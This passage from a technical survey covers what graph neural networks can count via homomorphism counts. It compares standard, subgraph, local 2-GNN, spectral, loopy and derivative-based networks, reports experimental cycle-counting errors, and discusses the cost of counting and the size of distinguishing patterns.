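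According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), the limit set by colour refinement assumes that every function in the network is the same for all vertices, and that the network has no separate access to the adjacency matrix or to statistics of the whole graph. Features do not violate these assumptions, but they give colour refinement more information to start with.

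With features, an MPNN still determines exactly the homomorphism counts from labelled trees. But labels can force two vertices of a tree to map to the same vertex of the host graph, so these counts can detect cycles. Suppose exactly one vertex v of the host graph is marked, and let the pattern be a path with three edges whose two ends are both marked. A homomorphism must send both ends to v, so it is a closed walk of three steps from v, and the count is twice the number of triangles that contain v. If we mark any one vertex in the six-cycle and any one in the two triangles, the count is 0 for the first graph and 2 for the second, so an MPNN can distinguish the marked graphs.

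If every vertex has its own identifier, adding up these counts over all identifiers covers every triangle. But the identifiers are arbitrary, so the output should not depend on which vertex got which. The network has to learn this independence in training, whereas without identifiers it holds automatically.

Random identifiers make the output independent of the numbering on average. *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a classical method, Hutchinson's trace estimator, for estimating the number of cycles in this way. To count triangles, give each vertex v an independent random sign s(v), which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Three layers of plain sums turn the list s into A³s, where A is the adjacency matrix. Multiplying the result at each vertex by that vertex's sign and adding up gives

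Σ s(v) · s(w) · (A³)ᵥᵥᵥ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of vertices v and w, and the last factor is the number of three-step walks from v to w. The products s(v) · s(w) average 0 if v and w are different and always equal 1 if they are the same. The expected value is therefore the number of closed walks with three steps, which is six times the number of triangles.

For a single triangle, the result is 24 if all three signs agree, which has probability 1/4, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 6. The expected values are 12 for two triangles and 0 for the six-cycle, but the standard deviations of a single run are about 15 and 16. Averaging 100 independent runs reduces them to about 1.5 and 1.6, which is usually enough to tell the two graphs apart. Training cannot remove the error of a network without random features, but averaging more runs reduces the noise that random features add.

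Real-valued features also make aggregation harder. The sum over neighbours can record a whole multiset if the possible vectors form a countable list, as in the digits example. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports that for arbitrary real numbers, a vertex with n neighbours needs n aggregators to tell all multisets apart. For example, the sums of the first n powers of n real numbers determine their multiset.

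### Mean and maximum

If AGG takes the mean or the maximum, the network can lose information that colour refinement keeps. In an unlabelled graph, every vertex starts with the same vector, and the mean or maximum of equal vectors is that same vector. All vertices therefore have equal vectors in every layer, whatever their degrees, so the network cannot count edges.

Xu and colleagues show that, on labelled graphs, the mean records the proportions of the labels among the neighbours, and the maximum records only which labels occur. One red and one green neighbour give the same mean as two of each. The difference showed in their experiments on Reddit discussion threads, where the graphs have no vertex features. In a task with two equally common classes, GIN classified 92.4% of the threads correctly. The same network with means in place of sums classified 50.0% correctly, no better than guessing.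 It reached 71.2% when the vertices started with their degrees as features. In principle, it could then recover the sum over the neighbours by multiplying the mean by the degree.

One advantage of means is that they can multiply exactly. Suppose the network can also average over all vertices of the graph, and let p be the fraction of red vertices and q the fraction of blue ones. One such layer can give every vertex the number q. A single ReLU unit can then keep q at the red vertices and replace it with 0 at all others, because q is at most 1. The average of the new numbers is p · q, in a graph of any size.

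Sälzer, Bergsträßer and Lin (2026), in *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks*, prove that networks that aggregate with means can check polynomial conditions on the numbers of vertices with given labels, under mild assumptions such as one specially marked vertex. The mark's average over the graph is 1/n, where n is the number of vertices, which lets the network compare its fractions with whole numbers. For example, the number of red vertices times the number of blue ones exceeds the number of green ones exactly when the fraction of red vertices times the fraction of blue ones exceeds the fraction of green ones times 1/n. For conditions on the neighbours of a single vertex, Sälzer and colleagues also need sums or maxima, or graphs in which all vertices have the same degree. None of these networks can distinguish more graphs than colour refinement run with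 the same labels.

### Depth

A network with L layers corresponds to L rounds of colour refinement, and so to homomorphism counts from trees of depth at most L. Xu and colleagues used networks comparable to four rounds, which can determine the number of homomorphisms from paths with up to eight edges, because a path with eight edges has depth 4 when rooted in the middle. In larger graphs, four layers may miss differences that colour refinement would find in later rounds. For some pairs of graphs with n vertices, the network needs almost n layers to tell them apart.

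A network can count some long patterns with few rounds of colour refinement. *Caterpillar GNN* (Černý, 2025) studies networks that first colour the vertices with a few rounds of refinement and then count the walks with each sequence of colours. If the colours are the degrees, these counts carry exactly the same information as the homomorphism counts from caterpillars, the trees that become a path when we remove all their leaves. More rounds correspond to trees that become a path after we remove the leaves more times. Such a network can determine counts from very long trees that branch little, whereas an MPNN with few layers determines counts from short trees with any amount of branching.

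## What do more powerful graph neural networks count?

A standard graph neural network determines the homomorphism counts of forests and of no other patterns. A network that simulates 2-WL determines those of all patterns of treewidth at most 2. However, it stores a vector for every pair of vertices and combines each pair with all n vertices in every layer, so its memory grows with n² and its running time with n³. Many architectures are designed to count more patterns than the standard network while using less memory and time than the 2-WL network.

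The WL hierarchy compares more powerful graph neural networks only coarsely. It places many architectures above 1-WL and no higher than 2-WL, although they differ a great deal from one another. Others cannot be placed in the hierarchy. For example, one architecture marks two vertices of the host graph, in every possible way, and runs a standard network on each marked copy. The results determine the homomorphism count of the complete graph on four vertices, which 2-WL cannot count. They do not determine the count of three triangles in a row, each linked to the next by an edge, which 2-WL can count because the pattern has treewidth 2.

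### Homomorphism expressivity

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*, describe a network by the patterns it can count. The homomorphism expressivity of a network is a family of patterns with two properties:

1. The network fails to distinguish two graphs, whatever its weights, exactly when every pattern in the family has the same number of homomorphisms into both.
2. For every pattern outside the family, there are two graphs that the network does not distinguish but that have different counts from this pattern.

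The second property means that the family is homomorphism-distinguishing closed. It lets us compare two networks M and N by comparing their families. If M's family contains N's, then M distinguishes every pair of graphs that N distinguishes. If N's family has a pattern F that M's lacks, then by the second property there are two graphs that M does not distinguish but that have different homomorphism counts from F. The CFI graphs of F are such a pair. N distinguishes them by the first property, so M is at least as powerful as N exactly when M's family contains N's.

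Zhang and colleagues show that a network with a homomorphism expressivity can count copies of F exactly when its family contains every graph in the spasm of F.

Some networks have no such family. One example is a network that only detects whether a graph contains a triangle. It does not distinguish one triangle from two disjoint triangles, so every pattern in its family would need equally many homomorphisms into both. A pattern with c components has 2ᶜ times as many homomorphisms into two triangles as into one, so both numbers must be 0. A pattern with no homomorphisms into a triangle has none into a single vertex either. The family therefore could not distinguish a triangle from a single vertex, although the network can.

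The descriptions below cover connected patterns only. A disconnected pattern belongs to a family if all its components do.

### Marking a vertex

A subgraph network makes one copy of the host graph for each vertex u, marks u in that copy, runs the same standard network on all copies, and combines the results. Its family consists of the patterns that become a forest when we delete one suitable vertex.

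To see why it can count these patterns, let x be the vertex whose deletion leaves a forest, and count the homomorphisms that send x to u. These must send each neighbour of x to a neighbour of u. To enforce this, we delete x and attach to each of its former neighbours a new leaf that must map to the marked vertex u. For the triangle, this gives the path with two marked ends from the previous section. A standard network can count the homomorphisms from the resulting labelled forest into the marked copy, and summing over all u gives the full count.

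All cycles belong to the family. The complete graph on four vertices and the graph of two triangles linked by an edge do not, because deleting any vertex from either one leaves a triangle.

Neuen and Seppelt give a short proof that counts from these patterns determine no others, and it works for any number k of deleted vertices. Suppose that deleting a set S of k vertices turns F into a forest, and that F has a weak oddomorphism to a connected graph B. If we delete the images of S from B, the rest of B still has a weak oddomorphism from some subgraph of F without S, which is a forest. Weak oddomorphisms never increase treewidth, so the rest of B is also a forest, and B therefore becomes a forest after at most k deletions. By Roberson's criterion, if a connected graph B cannot be turned into a forest this way, its two CFI graphs have equal counts from every such F but different counts from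 B.

Networks that mark k vertices can count homomorphisms from exactly the graphs that become forests after deleting at most k vertices. For k ≥ 2, these networks are incomparable with k-WL. They can count the complete graph on k + 2 vertices, because deleting k of them leaves an edge, but k-WL cannot, because the graph has treewidth k + 1. Conversely, k-WL can count a row of k + 1 disjoint triangles joined by edges, which has treewidth 2, but the networks cannot, because deleting k vertices always leaves a triangle.

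The subgraph network is weaker when it produces an output for every vertex. It can count cycles of length up to 7 in the whole graph, but cycles through a given vertex u only up to length 4. The five-cycle through u folds onto a triangle abc with a tail from a to u, by the closed walk u, a, b, c, a, u. For a count over the whole graph, we can mark a and delete it, which leaves a forest, but for a count at u we must mark u, and deleting it leaves the triangle.

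### Nested ears

Three architectures assign a vector to every ordered pair (u, v) and differ in how they update it.

- The local 2-GNN replaces u by each of its neighbours, and v by each of its neighbours, and collects the resulting colours in two separate multisets.
- The local 2-FGNN runs through all w adjacent to u or v and keeps the colours of (w, v) and (u, w) together as a bundle.
- The 2-FGNN does the same for all vertices w, so it is as powerful as 2-WL.

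Zhang and colleagues use nested ear decompositions, which David Eppstein introduced in 1992, to describe their graph families. The example here is a large triangle cut into four small ones.

```
        a
       / \
      x---y
     / \ / \
    c---z---b
```

A nested ear decomposition divides the edges of a connected graph into a sequence of paths, called ears. Each ear after the first has one or both endpoints on a single earlier ear, its parent, and its other vertices are new. If both endpoints lie on the parent, the ear's interval is the part of the parent between them. Otherwise, the interval is empty. If two ears have the same parent, either their intervals must share no edge or the earlier ear's interval must lie inside the later one's.

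| Ear | Path | Parent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y | none | none |
| 2 | x, a, y | ear 1 | edge xy |
| 3 | x, z, y | ear 1 | edge xy |
| 4 | x, c, z | ear 3 | edge xz |
| 5 | z, b, y | ear 3 | edge zy |

A graph has a nested ear decomposition exactly when its treewidth is at most 2, so the graphs with such a decomposition form the family of the 2-FGNN. Stricter rules give the other families. In a strong decomposition, whenever two ears have the same parent, the earlier one's interval lies inside the later one's. The patterns with a strong decomposition form the family of the local 2-GNN. An almost-strong decomposition allows exceptions when the earlier interval is a single edge, and the patterns with one form the family of the local 2-FGNN.

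The decomposition in the table is almost strong but not strong, because ears 4 and 5 sit side by side on ear 3. Once the images of x and y are fixed, each candidate w for the image of z gives a number of places for c, which depends on (x, w), and a number of places for b, which depends on (w, y). We have to multiply the two numbers for the same w, so we need the bundle. The local 2-GNN has only the two separate multisets, and no other decomposition of this pattern avoids the problem. The local 2-FGNN has the bundle because z is adjacent to x.

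The local 2-FGNN fails when the middle vertex has no such edge. One example is a graph with three vertices x, y and z, no two of them adjacent, in which each pair has two common neighbours of its own. Three separate paths link any two of x, y and z, so every tree decomposition of width 2 must put all three in one bag. The local 2-FGNN never combines them because no two are adjacent, but 2-WL does.

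The two triangles linked by an edge do have a strong decomposition. If the triangles are abc and def and the link is cd, the ears are the paths abc, cde, ac and dfe, in that order. The standard network, the subgraph network, the local 2-GNN, the local 2-FGNN and 2-WL therefore form a strictly increasing chain. The triangle, the two linked triangles, the divided triangle, and the pattern with three non-adjacent vertices separate each member of the chain from the next, in that order.

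Cycle counts alone do not distinguish most of the networks in this chain. All of them except the standard one count cycles up to length 7 in the whole graph, but no longer ones. The local 2-GNN also counts the cycles up to length 7 through a given vertex or edge. Zhang and colleagues show that the local k-GNN lies strictly between (k − 1)-WL and k-WL in expressive power for every k ≥ 2.

### Eigenvalues and parallel trees

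Some networks use the spectrum of the adjacency matrix A. We can write A = Σ λ P_λ, where the sum runs over the distinct eigenvalues λ and P_λ is the projection onto the eigenspace of λ. A spectral-invariant network labels every pair (u, v) with each eigenvalue λ and the corresponding entry P_λ(u, v). Each vertex then receives messages from all vertices, along with these labels.

Gai, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* that the family consists of parallel trees. A parallel tree is a tree with each edge replaced by one or more paths that share only their endpoints. The label of (u, v) determines the number of walks of every length ℓ from u to v, because Aˡ = Σ λˡ P_λ. If paths of lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ replace an edge, the number of ways to map them with their ends at u and v is the product of the m walk counts. We can then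 count homomorphisms from a parallel tree with the recursion for rooted trees, except that the sum runs over all vertices and each term is multiplied by this product.

For every d, a network with d layers counts exactly the parallel trees whose underlying tree has depth at most d, and each extra layer makes it strictly more powerful. The number of layers needed for full power can grow in proportion to the size of the graph.

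Two triangles linked by an edge form a parallel tree of depth 2, with underlying tree a, c, d, e, so a spectral-invariant network with two layers can count this graph, while subgraph networks cannot. The spectral-invariant network cannot count the fan, which consists of a four-vertex path and a vertex x adjacent to all of its vertices. A parallel tree without a cut vertex has at most two vertices of degree above 2, but the fan has three. Subgraph networks can count the fan, since deleting x leaves the path. With one layer, the spectral-invariant network is strictly weaker than the subgraph network, because every parallel tree of depth 1 becomes a forest when we delete its root. With any number of layers, it is strictly weaker than the local 2-GNN.

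One layer is enough to count copies of cycles up to length 6, and more layers extend this to length 7. The seven-cycle needs a second layer because it maps homomorphically onto a triangle with one pendant edge at each of two vertices, using three steps for the triangle and two for each pendant edge. This graph is a parallel tree of depth 2, since no single vertex is adjacent to both pendant leaves.

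The eigenvalues alone, without the projections, have a much smaller family. It consists of all cycles, the single vertex and the edge.

### Loops and triangles

In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy*, Paolino, Maskey and colleagues let each vertex v collect messages from its neighbours and from paths of at most r edges that join two neighbours of v and avoid v. A path with r edges forms a cycle of length r + 2 together with v. The paths never repeat a vertex, so the network counts copies of cycles directly, without using folded versions.

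With r = 6 the network counts eight-cycles, which 2-WL cannot do, and with r = 8 it counts ten-cycles, which 3-WL cannot do. But for any fixed r, it does not distinguish a cycle of length 2r + 6 from two cycles of length r + 3, although 2-WL does. In these graphs, the shortest path between two neighbours of v that avoids v has at least r + 1 edges, so the network has no more information than colour refinement. The network is therefore incomparable with 2-WL when r ≥ 6, and for each higher k, some choice of r makes it incomparable with k-WL.

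The network determines the homomorphism counts of all cactus graphs with cycles of length at most r + 2. A cactus graph is one in which every edge lies on at most one cycle. A chain of triangles is an example, so for any fixed number of marks, the network with r = 1 already counts some patterns that subgraph networks with that many marks cannot count.

Paolino and colleagues call this a loose lower bound and prove that the network also counts a larger class of "fan-cactus" graphs. The eight-cycle shows how loose the bound can be. If the network with r = 6 has an exact family, that family must contain the whole spasm of the eight-cycle, including the complete graph on four vertices. Neuen and Seppelt proved that cactus graphs are homomorphism-distinguishing closed, which settles what cactus counts can distinguish. The loopy network, however, has more information than these counts.

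*Message Passing on the Edge* (Barceló, Jogl and colleagues, 2026) introduces EB-1WL, a test that colours each ordered pair (u, v) of adjacent vertices instead of single vertices. The new colour of (u, v) records the old colours of the edges at u and at v. For every common neighbour y of u and v, it also records the colours of (u, y) and (v, y) together.

The test is stronger than the loopy one with r = 1, which records the edges among the neighbours of each vertex. Barceló and colleagues show this with two graphs, each with 16 vertices arranged in a circle. Each vertex is adjacent to those at distances 1, 2 and 4 around the circle in the first graph, and 1, 3 and 4 in the second. Every vertex in both graphs has six neighbours and lies in six triangles, so the loopy test with r = 1 gives all vertices the same colour. But every edge of the second graph lies in two triangles, while edges of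 length 1, 2 and 4 in the first graph lie in two, three and one triangles respectively. The four-cycle with one diagonal therefore has 32 · (4 + 9 + 1) = 448 homomorphisms into the first graph and 96 · 4 = 384 into the second.

EB-1WL determines the counts of all chordal patterns of treewidth at most 2. A graph is chordal if it has no induced cycle of length 4 or more. We can build any chordal pattern of treewidth at most 2 one vertex at a time, with each new vertex adjacent to no earlier vertex, to one, or to two that are adjacent to each other. The stable colour of an edge determines how many common neighbours its endpoints have for each combination of colours. We can therefore count the possible images of the pattern's vertices one vertex at a time.

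The divided triangle is chordal, so EB-1WL can count it although the local 2-GNN cannot. But EB-1WL cannot count the four-cycle, because an eight-cycle and two four-cycles contain no triangles and all their edges look alike to the test. The two methods are therefore incomparable. Barceló and colleagues prove that 2-WL distinguishes every pair of graphs that EB-1WL does. They also prove that EB-1WL corresponds exactly to counting logic with three variables in which the free variables of every formula must be mutually adjacent. For homomorphism counts, they prove only the lower bound.

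### Derivatives

*On the Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that feeds the derivatives of one network into a second network as additional input. Three layers that simply sum over neighbours turn the input x into A³x, so the derivative of v's output with respect to v's input is the number of closed three-step walks from v. These derivatives give the exact number of triangles, whereas random signs only estimate it.

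Higher derivatives can replace marks. Marking a vertex adds a number to its input, and a Taylor series gives the effect on the output. If the network's activation function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series, enough derivatives approximate the output on the marked copy to any precision. With derivatives at k vertices, the network can therefore count every pattern that can be turned into a forest by deleting at most k vertices. ReLU is not analytic, so this argument does not cover it.

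This family, too, is only a lower bound on what the network can count. The second network receives as a feature the number t(v) of closed three-step walks at each vertex v, so one layer can compute t(v) times the sum of t(u) over the neighbours u of v. Adding these products over all v gives the homomorphism count of two triangles linked by an edge, which does not become a forest after deleting one vertex. 2-WL also limits what the network can count. Each derivative of the output at v, taken at one vertex u, is a number attached to the pair (v, u), and the network combines these numbers by summing over one vertex at a time. The 2-WL colours determine all such sums, so the network cannot count the complete graph on four vertices.

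### Networks weaker than colour refinement

Černý's caterpillar networks count coloured walks, and the number of possible colour sequences grows exponentially with walk length. We can record these counts in a table with a row for each of the graph's n vertices and a column for each colour sequence, where each entry is the number of walks with that sequence that end at that vertex. The table has n rows, so at most n of its columns are linearly independent. The network uses a fixed rule to select a largest possible set of linearly independent columns in polynomial time, and every other column is a linear combination of these.

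The patterns for degree colours are caterpillars, which include all stars. Plain walk counts miss stars. The smallest tree that is not a caterpillar has three legs of two edges each. Caterpillar forests are closed under disjoint unions, deletions and contractions, and Neuen and Seppelt proved that every such class of forests is homomorphism-distinguishing closed, so the caterpillar family is exact. Černý aims to match the network to tasks that do not need more structure, while using fewer nodes in the hidden layers.

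### The families side by side

| Network | Connected patterns it counts | Family | Longest cycle whose copies it counts | A pattern it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar network with degree colours | Caterpillars | Exact | None | Tree with three legs of two edges |
| Standard network | Trees | Exact | None | Triangle |
| Spectral-invariant, one layer | Parallel trees of depth 1 | Exact | 6 | Two linked triangles |
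| Spectral-invariant, any depth | Parallel trees | Exact | 7 | Fan on a four-vertex path |
| Subgraph network, one mark | A forest after one deletion | Exact | 7 | Two linked triangles |
| Local 2-GNN | Strong nested ear decomposition | Exact | 7 | Divided triangle |
| Local 2-FGNN | Almost-strong nested ear decomposition | Exact | 7 | Three non-adjacent vertices, each two with two common neighbours |
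| 2-FGNN (2-WL) | Treewidth at most 2 | Exact | 7 | Complete graph on four vertices |
| Loopy network | Cactus graphs with cycles up to r + 2, and others | Lower bound | r + 2 | Cycle of length r + 3 |
| EB-1WL | Chordal graphs of treewidth at most 2 | Lower bound | 3 | Four-cycle |
| Derivatives at one vertex | A forest after one deletion, and others | Lower bound | 7 | Complete graph on four vertices |

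### What trained networks count

Zhang and colleagues trained networks of roughly equal size to count the cycles in a whole graph and the cycles through each vertex. The table gives the normalised mean absolute error on test graphs.

| Network | Count | 3-cycle | 4-cycle | 5-cycle | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whole graph | 0.358 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.146 |
| Subgraph | Whole graph | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
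| Local 2-GNN | Whole graph | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Standard | Each vertex | 0.600 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.207 |
| Subgraph | Each vertex | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| Local 2-GNN | Each vertex | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

The subgraph network's error for single vertices jumps from 0.005 for the four-cycle to 0.092 for the five-cycle, and the theory predicts that the network's limit lies between these two cycles. The error for whole graphs does not jump there, which the theory also predicts.

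The limits were less clear in a second experiment, where the networks learned the homomorphism counts of eight patterns, two of which the local 2-GNN cannot determine. Its errors on these two were 0.010 and 0.008, compared with 0.004 and 0.008 for the local 2-FGNN, which can determine both. A network that cannot separate certain specially built pairs of graphs can still predict a count well on typical graphs.

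Eitan and colleagues found the same for the complete graph on four vertices. They used 5,000 random graphs and counted patterns at each vertex. GNN-AK+ is a subgraph network, and SiLU is an analytic activation function. The network with return probabilities receives, for each vertex, the probabilities that a random walk starting there is back there after a given number of steps.

| Network | 3-cycle | 4-cycle | 5-cycle | 6-cycle | Complete graph on four vertices |
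|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3515 | 0.2742 | 0.2088 | 0.1555 | 0.1645 |
| Standard with return probabilities | 0.0645 | 0.0264 | 0.0746 | 0.0578 | 0.0905 |
| GNN-AK+ | 0.0004 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0238 | 0.0049 |
| Derivatives, ReLU | 0.0012 | 0.0046 | 0.0210 | 0.0380 | 0.0293 |
| Derivatives, SiLU | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0068 | 0.0222 | 0.0055 |

SiLU did better than ReLU on every pattern, which fits the role of analytic functions in the proof. Most of the gain came from first derivatives. For the six-cycle, first derivatives cut the error from 0.1555 to 0.0275, second derivatives cut it to 0.0223, and higher derivatives made little difference. The errors in this table and the previous one are not directly comparable, since even the standard networks differ between the two experiments.

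Barceló and colleagues tested distinguishing power on BREC, a collection of graph pairs that colour refinement does not distinguish. The table gives the number of pairs each method distinguished in each category.

| Method | Basic | Regular | Extension | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network with triangle counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network based on EB-1WL | 59 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Loopy network, r = 4 | 60 | 100 | 95 | 2 |
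| 2-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

The loopy network distinguished twice as many regular pairs as 2-WL but almost none of the CFI pairs. A single ranking by WL dimension cannot describe this result. The zeros in the first row show that EB-1WL does more than count triangles at each vertex.

More expressive networks also did somewhat better on molecules. On a subset of the ZINC dataset, where the task is to predict a chemical property, Zhang and colleagues measured errors of 0.110 for the subgraph network, 0.069 for the local 2-GNN and 0.064 for the local 2-FGNN. On the Alchemy dataset, the three errors were much closer, at 0.116, 0.114 and 0.111.

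## How large must the patterns be, and what does counting cost?

The theorems compare graphs by infinitely many homomorphism counts, but a program can compute only finitely many. How useful the counts are in practice depends on how long each takes to compute, how large the patterns must be, and how many are needed.

### Counting bag by bag

A pattern with f vertices has nᶠ maps into a host graph with n vertices, and checking them all is feasible only for tiny patterns. A tree decomposition of width k lets us check far fewer. We choose a root for the decomposition and work from the leaves towards it.

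1. At each bag, go through all maps of its vertices (at most k + 1) into the host graph. Discard those that send an edge inside the bag to two vertices that are not adjacent.
2. Give each remaining map a value, the product of the matching entries in the tables of the bags directly below. At a leaf the value is 1.
3. Add up the values of all maps that agree on the vertices shared with the bag above, and store the sums in a table.
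4. At the root, add up all the values. The total is hom(F, G).

Every edge lies in some bag, so the procedure checks them all, and the branches below a bag are again independent. Each bag requires at most nᵏ⁺¹ maps, and f bags are always enough, so the running time is of order f · nᵏ⁺¹ for fixed k. Welke, Thiessen and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation-Complete Graph Representations with Homomorphisms*, call this the best known exact method and credit it to Díaz, Serna and Thilikos.

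For example, let the pattern be a "house", a four-cycle 1, 2, 3, 4 with a fifth vertex adjacent to 1 and 2. The bags {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, arranged in a path in that order and rooted at {1, 2, 5}, form a decomposition of width 2. The host is the triangle a, b, c with the path c, d, e attached at c.

The first bag contains the edges 34 and 41, so for each choice of images of 1 and 3, its table gives the number of their common neighbours, which are the possible images of 4.

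| Image of 1 \ image of 3 | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second bag adds vertex 2. If 1 goes to a and 2 goes to b, then 3 can go to a or c, and the first table gives 2 + 1 = 3 ways to place 3 and 4. The root adds the choices for 5.

| Images of 1 and 2, in either order | Ways to place 3 and 4 | Ways to place 5 | Product |
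|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a, c | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| c, d | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| d, e | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 11, and counting both orders of each pair gives 22 homomorphisms from the house. The procedure checked 3 · 5³ = 375 partial maps, while there are 5⁵ = 3125 maps from the house into this host. With 1,000 host vertices, the numbers are 3 · 10⁹ and 10¹⁵.

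Counting copies in this way can take longer than counting homomorphisms, because the formula for copies includes the folded versions of the pattern. The path on eight vertices has treewidth 1, but counting its copies this way requires counting homomorphisms from the complete graph on four vertices, which takes the procedure time of order n⁴.

### Why treewidth sets the limit

For any single pattern, the running time is polynomial in n. The exponent matters when the patterns come from an infinite class and we want one algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the sizes of both pattern and host. The bag-by-bag procedure achieves this for every class of bounded treewidth. As Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth recall, Dalmau and Jonsson proved in 2004 that no other class allows it, under a common assumption of complexity theory. The assumption is that no algorithm counts the sets of r mutually adjacent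 vertices in time f(r) · nᶜ, for any function f and any constant c independent of r.

The reason is that a class of unbounded treewidth contains patterns with arbitrarily large grids as minors, and homomorphisms from a grid can encode sets of mutually adjacent vertices. To find r such vertices in a graph G, we take a grid with a row for each number from 1 to r and a column for each pair of them. We then build a host graph from G in which a homomorphism that respects the positions in the grid assigns a vertex vᵢ of G to each row i and an edge of G to each column, and the edge contains vᵢ exactly when the column's pair contains i. The edge in the column for i and j therefore joins vᵢ and vⱼ. These homomorphisms correspond to the ordered lists of r mutually adjacent vertices, so counting them quickly would contradict the assumption.

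### How large a distinguishing pattern can be

By Lovász's theorem, any two non-isomorphic graphs have different homomorphism counts from some pattern with no more vertices than the smaller graph. The proof uses subgraphs of the two graphs as patterns. It does not work when patterns must have treewidth at most k, because those subgraphs may have larger treewidth.

Seppelt proved that if k-WL distinguishes two graphs G and H with n vertices each, then some pattern of treewidth at most k with at most 2^O(nᵏ⁺¹) vertices has different counts in G and H. We can build the patterns of treewidth at most k from small pieces with k + 1 labelled vertices, by gluing two labelled patterns together or by moving a label to a new isolated vertex. The counts of a labelled pattern, for all placements of its labels in G and H, form a list of 2nᵏ⁺¹ numbers. We keep a new pattern whenever its list is not a linear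 combination of the lists we already have. This can happen at most 2nᵏ⁺¹ times, and each time the largest pattern at most doubles in size. After that, the list of every further pattern is a linear combination of the lists we kept. If all the kept patterns had equal total counts in G and H, every pattern of treewidth at most k would too, and k-WL would not distinguish the graphs.

Such a pattern can be far larger than the hosts, but until recently the best published lower bound on its size was polynomial, of order nᵏᐟ². Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth point out that, when k is large enough, earlier results already imply a lower bound exponential in nᵋ for some constant ε > 0. Every graph with N vertices and treewidth k has a tree decomposition of width at most 3k + 2 and depth of order log N. There are also pairs of graphs that k-WL distinguishes and for which even the stronger (3k + 2)-WL needs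 at least nᵋ rounds. If a pattern of treewidth k distinguishes such a pair, its decompositions of width at most 3k + 2 must have depth at least of order nᵋ, so log N is also at least of order nᵋ.

Their main theorem gives a much stronger bound. For every k ≥ 3 and all sufficiently large n, there are two graphs with about n vertices that k-WL distinguishes, but every pattern of treewidth at most k that distinguishes them has at least 2^Ω(nᵏᐟ²) vertices. For k = 3, the smallest such pattern has between 2^Ω(n¹·⁵) and 2^O(n⁴) vertices in the worst case.

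### Two linked grids

The hosts in this theorem come from systems of equations modulo 2, like the CFI graphs. We start with a single grid of width k, which has an equation at every crossing point and an unknown on every edge, including edges that wrap around each row. Extra equations set one of the k vertical unknowns at the top to 1 and the others to 0, so their sum is odd. When we add the equations in a row, the horizontal unknowns cancel because each occurs twice, so the vertical unknowns above the row have the same sum as those below it. The sum at the bottom must therefore also be odd, but further equations set all the unknowns there to 0, so the system has no solution. We can find this contradiction by moving down row by row, looking at no more than k + 1 equations at a time. The matching pattern is the grid itself, which has treewidth k and only as many vertices as the grid has equations.

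Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth place two such grids side by side and link them after every 3k rows. At a link, the sum above equals the sum of both grids' values below. If the sum above is odd, exactly one of the two sums below is odd, but the equations do not determine which. To reach a contradiction, we must follow the left grid in one case and the right grid in the other, and each case splits again at the next link. A tree decomposition needs a separate branch for each case because its branches cannot rejoin. With h links, the number of branches grows like 2ʰ.

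The construction merges many of the unknowns so that h can be large while the hosts stay small. It cuts the grids into h blocks and chooses pairwise coprime numbers p₁, …, pₖ whose product is h. A vertical unknown in column i then equals the one in the same position pᵢ · pᵢ₊₁ blocks further down, with p₁ following pₖ, and a horizontal one repeats after pᵢ blocks. Only the top and bottom blocks keep unknowns of their own. For k = 3 and the numbers 7, 8 and 9, there are 504 blocks, and merging reduces the number of equations from about 27,000 to about 3,500. Because 7, 8 and 9 are pairwise coprime, the whole arrangement repeats only after 504 blocks. In general, about n equations describe a number of blocks of order nᵏᐟ², which gives the exponent in the theorem.

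For fixed k, k-WL still runs in polynomial time on these graphs, because it stores one colour for each k-tuple and reuses it wherever needed. A pattern cannot reuse a result, so it must contain a new copy of the same part for every use. The theorem concerns specially built hosts, and a triangle or another small pattern separates many pairs of graphs. But a program that compares counts from all treewidth-k patterns up to some moderate size does not have the full power of k-WL.

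### What finitely many counts can decide

*On Algorithms Based on Finitely Many Homomorphism Counts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies which properties of a graph, whatever its size, we can decide by counting homomorphisms into it from a fixed, finite list of patterns. One pattern is enough to decide whether a graph contains r mutually adjacent vertices. More generally, a finite list can decide any property defined by finitely many forbidden induced subgraphs, because the number of induced copies is a combination of homomorphism counts. Having no vertex of degree above 3 is such a property. To decide whether all degrees are exactly 3, we also check that twice the number of edges is three times the number of vertices.

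Homomorphism counts from a finite list of patterns cannot decide whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. For example, ten disjoint triangles with 15 isolated vertices form a planar graph, while the complete graph on five vertices together with 20 disjoint edges is not planar. The single vertex, the edge and the triangle have 45, 60 and 60 homomorphisms into either graph. Chen and colleagues show that for any finite list of patterns, one can make the counts into a planar and a non-planar graph equal by adding suitable disjoint pieces. Such counts also cannot decide whether a graph is k-colourable, for any fixed k ≥ 2.

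No finite list of patterns can decide whether a graph has no isolated vertices. For any fixed r, a finite list can decide whether exactly r vertices have degree at least 1, but a graph on n vertices has no isolated vertices when that number equals n, and n has no upper limit. For hosts of one fixed size, a single large star determines all the degrees, but no star is large enough for hosts of every size. The proof that other patterns do not help either is the hardest in the paper.

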